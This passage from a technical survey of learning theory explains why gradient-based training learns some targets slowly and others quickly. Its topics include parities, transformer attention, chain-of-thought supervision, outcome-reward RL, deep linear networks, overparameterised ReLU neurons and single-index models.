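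The trained deep network can be converted efficiently into a standard one with log₂ d + 3 layers that meets the same conditions on activations and weights, so its advantage does not come from a more permissive architecture. But the guarantee does not cover ordinary gradient descent on all layers at once.

The result is consistent with Malach and colleagues' warning because the deep quadratic function has terms that are easy to learn. Its products of two bits carry a fraction 1/log₂ d of the mean square, so for d = 1,024 a linear predictor on all products of two bits, which are fixed features, can lower the squared error from 1 to 0.9. The deep network's first layer learns from the same signal. If the target contained only the two terms with d/2 bits each, it would be one of exponentially many mutually uncorrelated targets, and neither polynomially many fixed features nor any efficient statistical-query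 algorithm would do noticeably better than predicting zero.

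## Transformers: selecting tokens and writing intermediate steps

A fully connected network combines its inputs with the same weights for every example, while a transformer can select which parts to combine based on the input itself. A transformer can also write down an intermediate result and use it later. Theorists have proved separations based on each ability. Writing down intermediate steps makes even long parities easy to learn, provided training supplies labels for the steps.

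A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. To compute an output at one position, an attention layer takes that position's vector z, called the query, and gives every token zᵢ a score sᵢ = zᵢᵀWz, where W is a matrix of trained weights. The softmax function turns the T scores into positive weights that sum to 1,

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_T)).

The layer then returns the weighted average of the tokens, multiplied by a second trained matrix. In a sequence of 200 tokens, a token whose score is 10 higher than every other token's gets 99% of the weight. W does not grow with the length of the sequence, because the layer uses the same W for every token.

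### Averaging the tokens that the input names

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, study a task that requires little more than selecting tokens. Each input consists of T tokens, each a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, and a random set of q positions. The target is the average of the tokens at those positions, so for the set {2, 5} it is ½(x₂ + x₅). Unlike in a parity problem, where the relevant subset is fixed and hidden, the subset here changes with every example and is given in the input.

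Each token carries a code eᵢ for its position, and the query carries a code e_y for the set. In the simplest version, eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and e_y has a 1 in each named position and zeros elsewhere. The dot product eᵢ·e_y is then 1 for the named tokens and 0 for the others. An attention layer solves the task if its score is C times this product, for a large C.

Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution. The weights start at zero and follow the exact population gradient of the squared loss. All positions play the same role in the data, so the gradient cannot favour any of them, and training changes only two numbers. One is C, and the other is a factor α that multiplies the layer's output. The weight on each named token is

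1/(q + (T − q)e^(−C)).

For T = 200 and q = 3, the three named tokens together have 1.5% of the weight at the start, 69% at C = 5 and 99.7% at C = 10. During training, α quickly rises to nearly 1. C grows fast until the named tokens have a substantial share of the weight, and then more slowly, so the loss falls like 1/t. With step size η, reaching a loss of ε takes at most about T²d/(ηε) steps, up to logarithmic factors.

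These codes have one entry for each token in the sequence. A second theorem uses random codes of +1s and −1s, scaled to unit norm, that have only about q log T entries and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The codes are redrawn at every training step. The shorter codes reduce the width of the attention layer to about d + q log T, although the proof requires q to stay constant as T grows. In the experiments, with T = 200, q = 3 and d = 5, the codes had 170 entries, only slightly fewer than 200.

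Changing the codes during training also helped with longer inputs. After training on 200 tokens, the layer's error went to zero on sequences of 250 to 400 tokens, while a layer trained with one fixed set of codes still had a clear error. Those experiments used fresh batches of 256 examples instead of the population gradient. The theorems also use a single matrix W in place of the key and query matrices, which ordinary transformers train separately.

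### How wide a fully connected network must be

A fully connected network receives all Td token entries as one list. If its first layer has fewer than Td neurons, its mean squared error is at least

(T − q)/(Tq(T − 1)),

whatever its depth, activation function and weights. Fewer than Td weighted sums cannot determine Td numbers, so the input can move in at least one direction without changing any of the sums. The target does change in that direction, at least for some named sets.

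With the numbers from the experiment, the first layer needs 1,000 neurons, and the lower bound on the error is about 0.0017. This is much smaller than the error of 1.67 from always predicting zero because the bound counts only one missing direction. The same argument applies to every further missing direction, and the errors add up, so a first layer with Td/2 neurons leaves about half of the error from always predicting zero.

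Wang and colleagues call the separation exponential because the width grows like log T for attention and like T for fully connected networks. This compares only the sizes of the networks. A first layer with Td neurons is only as wide as the input, so a fully connected network of polynomial size can still approximate the target, and no one has proved that gradient descent would fail to train it. The separation is therefore much weaker than the exponential lower bounds on training time for parities. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (2025) extends the task from averages to other functions of the named tokens.

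### Hidden subsets and noisy labels

Attention has no such advantage when the relevant positions are the same in every example and nothing in the input marks them. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) trained fully connected networks and transformers on the parity of a random half of d bits, in more than 50,000 runs. The standard fully connected network had three layers, with 320 neurons per hidden layer. The transformer had three blocks and about 35 times as many parameters. Both trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 256.

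With 8,000 training examples, both networks reliably learned parities on up to 16 input bits. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected network reached 22 bits. The transformer got worse. For d = 18, its accuracy on new inputs was:

| Training examples | After 10,000 steps | Steps proportional to examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 54% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 76% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 55% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 50% | 100% |

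With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorised the training set. With 80,000, it did not fit even the training set in 10,000 steps, but it learned the parity perfectly in 100,000 steps. With fresh examples at every step, it failed from d = 12 upwards. More varied data therefore slowed training, and a longer run could only partly make up for this. At d = 22, the transformer was still at 70% after 300,000 steps on 240,000 examples.

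When Paren flipped up to 40% of the labels, the fully connected network often memorised the errors, while the transformer was more likely to learn the underlying parity. However, the two networks differed in size, learning rate and regularisation, so we can't attribute these differences to attention alone. The experiments covered only small transformers and parities of up to about 15 relevant bits, and they don't establish how either network's running time grows.

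### Parity as a running product

The transformer's second ability helps far more with parities. Suppose that the target is x₃x₅x₈x₉. A model can write

y₁ = x₃x₅, y₂ = y₁x₈, y₃ = y₂x₉,

and y₃ is the answer. Every step is the product of only two tokens, and after the first step, one of them is the token that the model has just written.

In teacher forcing, training supplies the correct value of every step, and the model sees the correct earlier steps while it learns to predict the next one. Each step is then a parity of two tokens. For d = 100 and 50 relevant bits, there are at most 10,878 pairs of tokens at any step, compared with about 10²⁹ subsets of 50 bits. Only the right pair's product is correlated with the correct step. A staircase target provides similar intermediate signals, but combines them in a single label instead of giving each step its own.

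Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved the first guarantee of this kind in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. The target is the parity of an unknown half of d bits, and the intermediate results form a tree of products of two relevant bits, then of four, and so on. The model is a simple recurrent network, which processes one token at a time and updates an internal state. SGD trains only the matrix that updates the state. With labels for all the intermediate results, SGD reaches any chosen error in a polynomial number of training steps. Without the intermediate labels, gradient descent on the whole dataset needs exponentially many, by the variance bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

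After training, the model has to rely on its own earlier steps, which may be wrong. If it would get every step right when given correct earlier steps, it also gets the whole chain right. The error rate of the final answer is therefore at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. With 64 relevant bits, there are 63 steps, so an error rate of 0.1% per step gives at most 6.3% for the answer.

The same proof covers every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, because each gate of the circuit that computes the function can serve as an intermediate step. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from the final answers alone.

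Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of the standard BERT language model. It learned the task easily with the intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing about 32-bit inputs after more than two million training steps.

### One gradient step for a transformer

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a similar result for a transformer with one attention layer. "Chain of thought" means the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. After attention, the model applies a fixed function φ with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. The average of two signs is ±1 if they agree and 0 if they differ, so φ turns this average into their product. The layer only has to learn which two tokens to average at each step.

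All scores start at zero, so the layer first computes the average z of all m tokens available at a step. For z near zero, φ(z) is approximately a constant plus a multiple of z², so the gradient for the score of token t contains the expectation E[y·t·z], where y is the correct value of the step. Expanding z gives 1/m times the sum of E[y·t·t′] over all tokens t′. If t is one of the two right tokens, the term for its partner is 1 and the sum is 1. Otherwise every term is zero. The softmax contributes another factor of 1/m, so the signal is about 1/m², which is polynomially rather than exponentially small.

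With teacher forcing and slightly more than d² examples, one large gradient step raises the scores of exactly the right pair at every intermediate step, and the model computes the parity with an error that vanishes as d grows. The proof relies on the simplifying assumptions that φ is fixed in advance and suits parity, and that the scores depend only on token positions.

Without teacher forcing, mistakes in early steps spoil all later ones. Kim and Suzuki handle this with a filter that sets all later steps to zero until the earlier ones give varied outputs on extra unlabelled strings. The filter can detect an untrained step because its z is close to 0 and φ returns nearly −1 for every input. With the filter, the model learns one level of the tree per gradient step, so 32 relevant bits take five gradient steps.

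In experiments with 64 input bits and 100,000 examples, Kim and Suzuki used small learning rates and trained for 350 epochs. For 32 relevant bits:

- The model that trained on the final answer alone learned nothing.
- The model that trained on its own steps without a filter improved on some steps, but its final answers never beat chance.
- With teacher forcing or the filter, the model solved the task.

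Kim and Suzuki also extend the lower bound for training without intermediate steps to finite datasets, but the extended bound is weak. On n random examples, two different parities typically have a correlation of about 1/√n instead of zero, so the gradient can carry more signal when the dataset is small. The bound exceeds about d gradient evaluations only once there are around d¹⁵ examples, which is about 10²⁷ for d = 64. The same effect might help explain why Paren's transformer trained faster on fewer examples, but Paren did not measure gradients and leaves the mechanism open.

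How quickly a transformer learns intermediate steps depends on whether each step receives useful feedback. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows this for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If each step is rewarded for correctly continuing what the model has just written, even after a mistake, a one-layer transformer learns all the steps of a parity in one update. If training instead compares the model's steps with one fixed correct chain, a step gets useful feedback only once the previous ones are right, so the model learns one step per update. A reward for the final answer alone carries almost no information about the parity.

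### When few demonstrations show the steps

Most text gives answers without the intermediate steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) models this with the parity of all d bits. A fraction p of the training sequences includes every running product (x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on), and the rest contain only the input and the answer.

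A transformer trained to predict the next token learns the long sequences quickly but never learns the short ones. It writes a long, correct response with probability p and otherwise guesses between two answers, so it is right with probability (1 + p)/2, which is 62.5% when p = 0.25.

The result is worse if the model always chooses the most likely next token. Its first token is x₁, which begins every long response and, by the model's estimate, half of the short ones. Long responses make up a share p of all sequences, and short responses that begin with x₁ make up (1 − p)/2. If p is below 1/3, stopping after x₁ is therefore more likely than continuing, so the model outputs only x₁, which is right half the time. With d = 50 and p = 0.25, its accuracy was still at chance after nearly 13 million sequences.

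Reinforcement learning then quickly fixed this. In the simplest version, the model generates responses and trains only on the correct ones. All the long responses are correct and half of the short ones are, so the odds of a long response double in every round. At p = 0.25 the odds are 1 to 3, and one round raises them to 2 to 3, a share of 40%, which is above the threshold. Passing the threshold takes six rounds from p = 0.01 and 19 from one in a million. In the experiments, accuracy rose to 100% and the typical response grew from 1 token to 50.

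Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a chain of linear predictors, with a reward that checks the whole response. The first phase takes time polynomial in d and 1/p, so the demonstrations may be rare but not exponentially rare. The model learns the running product from the demonstrations, not through reinforcement learning. When a model multiplying seven-digit numbers saw the intermediate steps in only 10% of its examples, it did not learn the long format in the first phase, and reinforcement learning could not help.

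The mechanism also seems to operate in pretrained models. Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters was fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, 5% of which included the intermediate steps. Once reinforcement learning began, it quickly matched the accuracy of a model that had seen the steps for every problem, then improved further, probably by using what it had learned in pretraining.

### Rewards for the final answer alone

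Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study when a model can learn the right steps without demonstrations, using a checker that accepts or rejects only its final answer. Their model already has a fixed set of skills and learns which one to apply at each of S steps, training only on accepted responses.

For each step and skill, the task-advantage ratio ρ is the probability of an accepted answer when the model uses that skill at that step, divided by the probability when it does not. The expected change in the skill's score is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ, so training reinforces the skill if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1.

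Suppose that ρ is at least 1 + α for the correct skill at every step and below 1 for all others, for every model that is at least as likely as the initial one to choose the correct skills. Then training reaches an error of ε in a number of iterations proportional to

(1 + 1/α) · S² log(S/μ)/μ²,

where μ is the smaller of ε and the initial probability of choosing the correct skill at the step where that probability is lowest. If every wrong step halves the chance of an accepted answer, α is at least 1 however long the chain is, and the time grows only quadratically with S.

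Parity is the exponential case. The model reads the bits one by one and decides whether to multiply each into the running product. If it makes all d choices correctly, the answer is always right, and otherwise it is right half the time. Starting from random choices, a correct decision on one bit helps only if the other d − 1 are correct as well, so

α = 1/2^(d−1).

For d = 30, that is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Here too, a partly correct subset gets no credit, although the model has the right skills and only has to combine them.

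Training can also settle on a wrong method. In another example, the model writes two digits, each 1 or 2. The checker always accepts 11, accepts 22 for half of the prompts, and rejects 12 and 21. If the model writes 1 with probability p₀ at each step, a first digit of 1 leads to acceptance with probability p₀, and a first digit of 2 with probability (1 − p₀)/2. When p₀ is below 1/3, a first digit of 2 is accepted more often, so training reinforces it and ends with 50% accuracy. In the experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, long responses became more common from any starting share because they were always correct, whereas here a first digit of 1 is rewarded only if the second is also 1.

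It is a strong assumption that skills are fixed and do not interfere with one another. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses the weights of a transformer with one attention layer and no softmax. The input lists the links of two chains of n points in arbitrary order and gives a starting point. The model must output the end of the chain containing that point. If a standard conjecture about circuits holds, no transformer of fixed depth can always do this in one step, so the model must write intermediate points even to represent the solution.

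The reward depends only on the final point. If enough training examples start near the end of a chain, reinforcement learning teaches the model in polynomial time to follow the links one by one, and the trained model also succeeds from starting points further from the end than any in training. If almost no training examples start near the end, the model's behaviour barely changes, even after exponentially many training steps.

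## Extra layers and extra neurons that slow training

Most of the slow cases so far involve a target with something hidden in it, such as a subset of bits. Training can also become exponentially slower on very easy targets when the network has more layers or neurons than it needs, even though the larger network can represent the target exactly. A single weight learns to multiply its input by −1 in a few steps, but a long chain of weights can need a number of steps exponential in its length. One ReLU neuron learns to copy another much faster than two or more neurons do, and this gap is exponential in the number of digits of accuracy. Neither gap is exponential in the input size.

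### A chain of single weights

Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with k layers of one neuron each and no activation function. The network multiplies its input by P = w₁w₂⋯w_k, so at every depth it can represent the same functions as a single weight. If the target is to multiply by −1, the squared loss is ½(P + 1)², and the gradient for the weight w_j is

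(P + 1) · ∏_{i≠j} wᵢ.

For k = 1, the product of the other weights is empty and equals 1, so a step size of ½ halves the error P + 1 at every step and shrinks it by a factor of about a billion in thirty steps. For k = 50, each weight's gradient contains the product of the 49 other weights.

Xavier initialisation, a standard choice, scales the random starting weights to keep the average squared output the same at every depth. In layers of one neuron, the weights have mean 0 and variance 1. The mean square of P is 1, but only because a few rare products are very large. For a standard normal weight, ln|w| averages −0.635, so the typical size of a product of k weights is about exp(−0.635k). At k = 50 this is about 10⁻¹⁴, give or take a factor of a few thousand. With a step size of 1, a typical weight moves by only about that much per step.

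Shamir shows that the gradient stays tiny throughout a region around the starting weights, so it cannot grow quickly from its small initial value. With high probability, for some constant C, the product of any k − 1 of the starting weights is at most exp(−2Ck) in absolute value, and no weight is smaller than exp(−Ck) in absolute value. To double such a product, the weights must move a distance of about exp(−Ck)/√k. Until then, the gradient is at most about √k·exp(−2Ck), so leaving the region with a step size of 1 takes about exp(Ck)/k steps. Even with a step size of exp(Ck/2), the number of steps is exponential in k.

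### Crossing zero

Starting every weight close to 1 keeps the products large at first, but P then starts near +1 and must reach −1, so some weight must change sign. When the step size η is small, each step changes every w_j² by almost exactly the same amount, −2η(P + 1)P, so weights that start nearly equal shrink together.

Suppose k = 50 and all weights start between 0.99 and 1.01. Their squares differ by at most 0.04, so when the first weight reaches zero, the others are at most about 0.2. The gradient that has to push this weight across zero is then at most 0.2⁴⁹, about 6 × 10⁻³⁵.

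Shamir proves that training from such near-identity weights also takes at least e^(ck) steps for some constant c > 0. The bound holds for any step size below a fixed constant. It is nearly tight, because exp(O(k log k)) steps are enough to reach any fixed accuracy from typical starting weights with a suitably small step size. Once one weight turns negative, the others start to grow and the loss falls quickly.

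If all weights start exactly equal and positive, training with small steps never changes the sign of any weight, and the weights approach the saddle point where they are all zero. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) describes a similar trap for linear networks that have to learn the reverse of an earlier task. In exact arithmetic, training converges to a saddle point. Simulations escape after a long delay, but only because of rounding errors.

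### Matrices instead of single weights

Layers of one neuron are unusual, so Shamir also ran experiments in which each layer was a 25 × 25 matrix. The target was the negative identity matrix, −I, which flips the sign of every vector. For each depth from 2 to 8, he ran gradient descent 50 times for each of three kinds of starting weights. A run ended when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion steps.

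- With Xavier weights, the number of steps grew roughly exponentially with depth.
- With the identity plus small random entries of variance 1/(25k)², it also grew roughly exponentially.
- With the identity plus larger random entries of variance 1/(25k), there was no exponential growth.

At depth 8, the two variances give typical entries of 0.005 and 0.07. Shamir's explanation is that a single number must pass through zero to change sign, whereas a matrix can change continuously into another while avoiding any given point, including zero. Further experiments with other targets suggested that the exponential slowdown can occur but is uncommon.

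The lower bound extends to matrices only in special cases. If the starting weight matrices and the target are all diagonal, the weight matrices stay diagonal during training, and the problem splits into independent chains of single weights.

### Wider layers and orthogonal starting weights

Wider layers reduce the random shrinkage that makes the gradients small. A suitably scaled Gaussian layer with m neurons preserves the squared length of a vector on average, but it multiplies the typical length by about exp(−1/(2m)), or about exp(−L/(2m)) after L layers. This factor is about 0.6 for 50 layers of 50 neurons, compared with 10⁻¹⁴ for 50 layers of one neuron.

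Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent from Gaussian weights trains a deep linear network in a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε), where ε is the remaining loss and κ measures how unevenly the inputs are spread over different directions. The width must be at least proportional to the depth, with a factor that depends on the data and the output size. A single linear layer takes the same number of steps, up to a constant factor, so the number of steps does not grow with depth.

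The width has to grow almost this fast. Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, consider networks in which every layer, including the input and output, has at most about L^(1−γ) neurons, for some γ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 0.9, the loss then stays between 0.4 and 0.6 times the squared size of the labels for exp(Ω(L^γ)) steps. A network that always outputs zero would have a loss of 0.5 times the squared size of the labels.

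Hu and colleagues prove that if the weights start as scaled random orthogonal matrices, the necessary width depends on the data, the output size and the target but not on the depth L. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so a product of any number of them also preserves length. During training, each layer moves by a distance proportional to 1/L, so all the changes together alter the products of layers by at most 10%.

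Hu and colleagues trained linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700 for up to 10,000 steps. The smallest width at which training succeeded grew linearly with depth when the initial weights were Gaussian, but was roughly the same at every depth when they were orthogonal.

Orthogonal initialization doesn't help the chain of single weights. Shamir notes that in one dimension, orthogonal means +1 or −1. The product of the weights starts at +1 half the time. The weights then shrink together towards zero because they all have the same absolute value, so the product never reaches −1.

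### Identity layers and residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a linear layer computes x + Ux instead of Wx. If U starts near zero, the layer starts near the identity. Residual connections are common in very deep networks. Linear networks show one reason they may help, and when that reason does not apply.

Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, start every layer exactly at the identity. They first consider targets Φ that are symmetric and positive definite, which means that Φ stretches or shrinks space by positive factors, its eigenvalues, along perpendicular directions. All the layers then remain equal, and each eigenvalue learns independently of the others. If μ is a layer's eigenvalue in one direction and λ is the target's, a step of size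 η changes μ to

μ + ημ^(L−1)(λ − μ^L).

This is the chain of single weights again, with equal weights and a positive target. The eigenvalue μ moves from 1 to the L-th root of λ without overshooting. For λ = 0.5 and L = 50, it moves only from 1 to 0.986, so the factor μ^(L−1) never falls below about 0.5. The number of steps is polynomial in the depth and in the ratio of the target's largest to smallest eigenvalue.

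If a symmetric target has a negative eigenvalue −λ and the depth L is even, the same method never fits the target. Each layer has the same real eigenvalue μ in that direction, and μ^L can't be negative, so the loss never falls below λ²/2. Penalising layers for moving away from the identity doesn't help. The method also fails on some targets with a positive determinant, even though deep networks of near-identity layers can represent them.

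The chain learns −1 quickly from a slightly different starting point. Wu, Wang and Ma (2019), in *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*, set the output layer to zero and all other layers to the identity. In the chain, this means the last weight, w_k, starts at 0 and the others start at 1. The gradient for w_k is then 1, so w_k turns negative on the first step. With very small steps, the difference between the squares of any two weights stays constant, so every other weight w satisfies w² = 1 + w_k² and never falls below 1. The gradient for w_k is therefore always at least as large as the error, and the loss after time t is at most e^(−2t) times its starting value.

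The result holds for any square target matrix, and gradient descent with finite steps reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps proportional to L³ log(1/ε). In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the number of steps grew more slowly, roughly like √L for the target −I and like L for random targets. *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets* (Zou, Long and Gu, 2020) gives another solution, which starts all the residual weights at zero and adds suitable input and output matrices that training doesn't change.

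*A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that gradient descent converges quickly if the weights of neighbouring layers start out balanced in size and the whole network starts closer to the target than any matrix of lower rank. In the chain of single weights, the only matrix of lower rank is 0, so the second condition requires P to be negative from the start.

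These results suggest that residual connections help by keeping the product of the other layers close to the identity, which stops gradients from vanishing with depth. They don't prove that residual connections are enough, because Shamir's lower bound also applies to near-identity weights. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) gives an example in which scalar residual layers start at the identity and can represent −1, but their loss only approaches ½, the loss of the zero function. The positive results also don't cover nonlinear networks, where extra layers can represent new functions.

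According to *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026), smooth nonlinear networks with small starting weights have the same kind of delay as deep linear ones, except that only the layers that suppress the signal count towards the depth. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that depth can also reduce training time.

### Several neurons learning one

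Extra neurons can slow training even with a single hidden layer. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) studies learning one ReLU neuron σ(v·x) with Gaussian inputs and the squared loss. The network is a sum of n ReLU neurons σ(wᵢ·x) with small random starting weights.

Earlier work showed that with n = 1 neuron the loss falls exponentially with the number of steps T. Xu and Du prove that for n ≥ 2 it falls only like 1/T³. If the step size is 1 and the loss is e^(−T) for one neuron and 1/T³ for several, reaching a loss of 10⁻⁹ takes 21 steps with one neuron and 1,000 with several. Reaching 10⁻¹⁸ takes 42 steps with one neuron and a million with several. The gap grows exponentially with the number of digits of accuracy, but it is small at low accuracy. A loss of 10⁻³ takes 7 steps with one neuron and 10 with several.

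The slowdown comes from neurons that cancel each other's errors. Suppose two neurons have weight vectors w₁ and w₂ that tilt away from v by a small angle θ in opposite directions, with w₁ + w₂ = v. On inputs where both are active, their outputs add up to exactly v·x. Where both are inactive, the output is correctly 0. The network is wrong only on inputs that activate just one of the neurons. These are a fraction of about θ of all inputs, and the squared error on them is about θ², so the loss is of order θ · θ² = θ³.

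The slope of the loss with respect to the tilt is therefore of order θ². Gradient descent shrinks the tilt at this rate, so after T steps the tilt is of order 1/T and the loss is of order 1/T³. A single tilted neuron has no second neuron to cancel its error, so it is wrong by about θ on roughly half of all inputs. Its loss is of order θ², and the slope is of order θ. At θ = 0.01, each step removes a constant fraction of the single neuron's tilt but only about 1% of the pair's.

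Xu and Du's proof applies this idea to any number of neurons. They take the part of each wᵢ that is perpendicular to v and add up the distances between these parts over all pairs of neurons. This sum shrinks no faster than 1/T, and the loss is at least a constant times the cube of this sum. Some starting weights avoid the slowdown, for example when all the perpendicular parts point in the same direction and so can't cancel, but random initialization produces such weights with probability zero.

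The upper bound holds for gradient descent, while the lower bound assumes infinitesimally small steps. Both require starting weights on a scale of at most about n^(−4226), which for n = 2 is about 10⁻¹²⁷². Xu and Du did not try to optimise these constants. In their experiments with more than one neuron, using starting weights of typical size 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the loss fell at close to the predicted rate of 1/T³.

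The slowdown also depends on the step size. *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth* (2024) shows that adapting the step size during training makes the loss fall almost exponentially again on this problem, because longer steps make up for the small gradient.

### A margin that improves logarithmically

Accuracy can improve even more slowly when the aim is to place a decision boundary as far as possible from the training examples. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with one input and two ReLU neurons,

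σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂).

The network has to output a negative number at x = −1 and a positive one at x = 1. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearer of the two points, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when the boundary is at 0. The larger the margin, the more an input has to change before the network misclassifies it.

Smorodinsky and colleagues use the exponential loss, exp(−y f(x)), and start from weights that classify both points correctly with a total loss below ½. Gradient descent with a step size of at most ½ approaches the best margin from almost all such weights, but the gap is still of order 1/ln t after t steps. Getting within ε of the best margin therefore takes a number of steps exponential in 1/ε, which is doubly exponential in the number of digits of accuracy.

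During training, each neuron eventually responds to only one of the two points. From then on, every step raises w₁ and b₁ by equal amounts, lowers w₂ and raises b₂ by equal amounts. The boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The denominator keeps growing, but only like ln t, because the gradient of the exponential loss shrinks as quickly as the loss. If the numerator is 1 and the step size is 0.05, reaching a margin of 0.99 takes roughly 10⁴⁴ steps.

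In 10,000 runs with a common random initialisation and zero constants b₁ and b₂, 2,368 learned to classify both points. The theory predicts a final numerator of at least 1 in about 10% of the successful runs, which matched the experiments. The successful runs began with the boundary at 0, the best possible place, but training moved it away and then slowly brought it back.

The paper also proves a bound that holds after a limited number of steps, but it is weak. It applies only when w₁ starts between 2.7 and 3 and w₂ starts between −0.5 and 0, which happens in only about 0.15% of random starts. The gap it proves is also small, at most about 0.024.

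Linear classifiers also approach their best margin at the rate 1/ln t, so the second neuron doesn't cause the delay. The result also doesn't compare a small network with a larger one. For linear classifiers, dividing the step size by the training loss improves the rate to 1/t. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in a ReLU network, such large steps could overshoot and permanently switch off neurons.

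## Targets that depend on one hidden direction

In Xu and Du's experiments, the target σ(v·x) depends on the input only through its projection onto one direction. Theorists call such targets single-index models and write them as

f*(x) = g(u·x).

Here x consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, u is an unknown unit vector, and g, the link function, turns one number into another. Linear regression is the case g(z) = z. Phase retrieval, reconstructing a signal from measurements that have lost their signs, is the case g(z) = z² or |z|. For any fixed link function that isn't constant, on the order of d examples contain enough information to determine u. But the number of steps SGD needs to find u depends on g. It can be about d, a higher power of d, or, for targets that oscillate quickly, more than any polynomial in d.

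### Hermite polynomials

Hermite polynomials play the same role for Gaussian inputs as parities do for inputs of ±1. There is one for each degree. After the constant h₀ = 1, the first four are

h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6, h₄(z) = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24.

If z is a standard Gaussian number, any two different Hermite polynomials h_j(z) and h_k(z) have correlation zero, and each has mean square 1. Every link function g with a finite mean square can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of these polynomials, and the weight on h_k is the correlation E[g(z)h_k(z)].

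Suppose that a learner guesses the direction w instead of u, where both are unit vectors. Let m = w·u be their overlap. Then

E[h_k(w·x) h_k(u·x)] = m^k,

and polynomials of different degrees remain uncorrelated. For k = 2, this follows from the fact that two Gaussian numbers a and b with correlation m satisfy E[a²b²] = 1 + 2m².

A partly correct direction therefore has some correlation with the target, unlike a partly correct subset in a parity problem. But a random direction in d dimensions overlaps with the hidden direction by only about 1/√d, so the correlation at the start of training is about d^(−k/2). For d = 1,000, it is about 0.03 for k = 1 and 0.000001 for k = 4.

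### The information exponent

Take a single neuron σ(w·x) whose weight vector has length 1, and train it with the correlation loss. If a_k and c_k are the Hermite weights of g and σ, the population loss is

−(a₀c₀ + a₁c₁m + a₂c₂m² + a₃c₃m³ + …).

In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020), Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced the information exponent s for the degree of the first term after the constant that does not vanish. As long as m is small, this term dominates, and the loss pulls w towards u with a strength of about

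s·a_s·c_s·m^(s−1).

With one fresh example per step and a step size η, the overlap grows on average by about ηm^(s−1) per step, up to constants. For s ≥ 3, the pull takes about d^((s−2)/2)/η steps to double the overlap from its starting value of 1/√d. The randomness of single examples limits η in the same way as for the parity x₁x₂x₃, so about d^(s−1) steps are necessary. Later doublings are faster because the pull grows with m, so the first few take up most of the time. For s = 2, the pull is proportional to m, the overlap grows exponentially, and about d log d steps are enough. For s = 1, the pull doesn't depend on m, and about d steps are enough. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants:

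| Information exponent | Example of g | Pull at the start | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU, sigmoid, z³ | 1 | 10³ |
| 2 | z² | 0.03 | 7 × 10³ |
| 4 | h₄ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁹ |

Ben Arous and colleagues prove these rates, up to logarithmic factors, for SGD that rescales w to length 1 after every step. Their upper bounds assume that the loss falls steadily as m goes from 0 to 1. Once the overlap reaches a constant size, training takes only about d more steps, whatever the link function. In simulations with d = 3,000 and the link function z³ − 3z, which has exponent 3, SGD used almost all of its 90 million examples to reach a noticeable overlap. When it started from an overlap of 0.5, it converged quickly, just as it did for z².

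Small changes to the link function can have large effects. The function z³ = √6·h₃(z) + 3z contains h₁, so its exponent is 1. Subtracting 3z removes h₁ and raises the exponent to 3. The neuron's activation function matters too. A linear neuron trained to fit z² − 1 has the same loss at every w, so w wanders at random. If a_s and c_s have opposite signs, gradient descent moves the overlap back towards zero.

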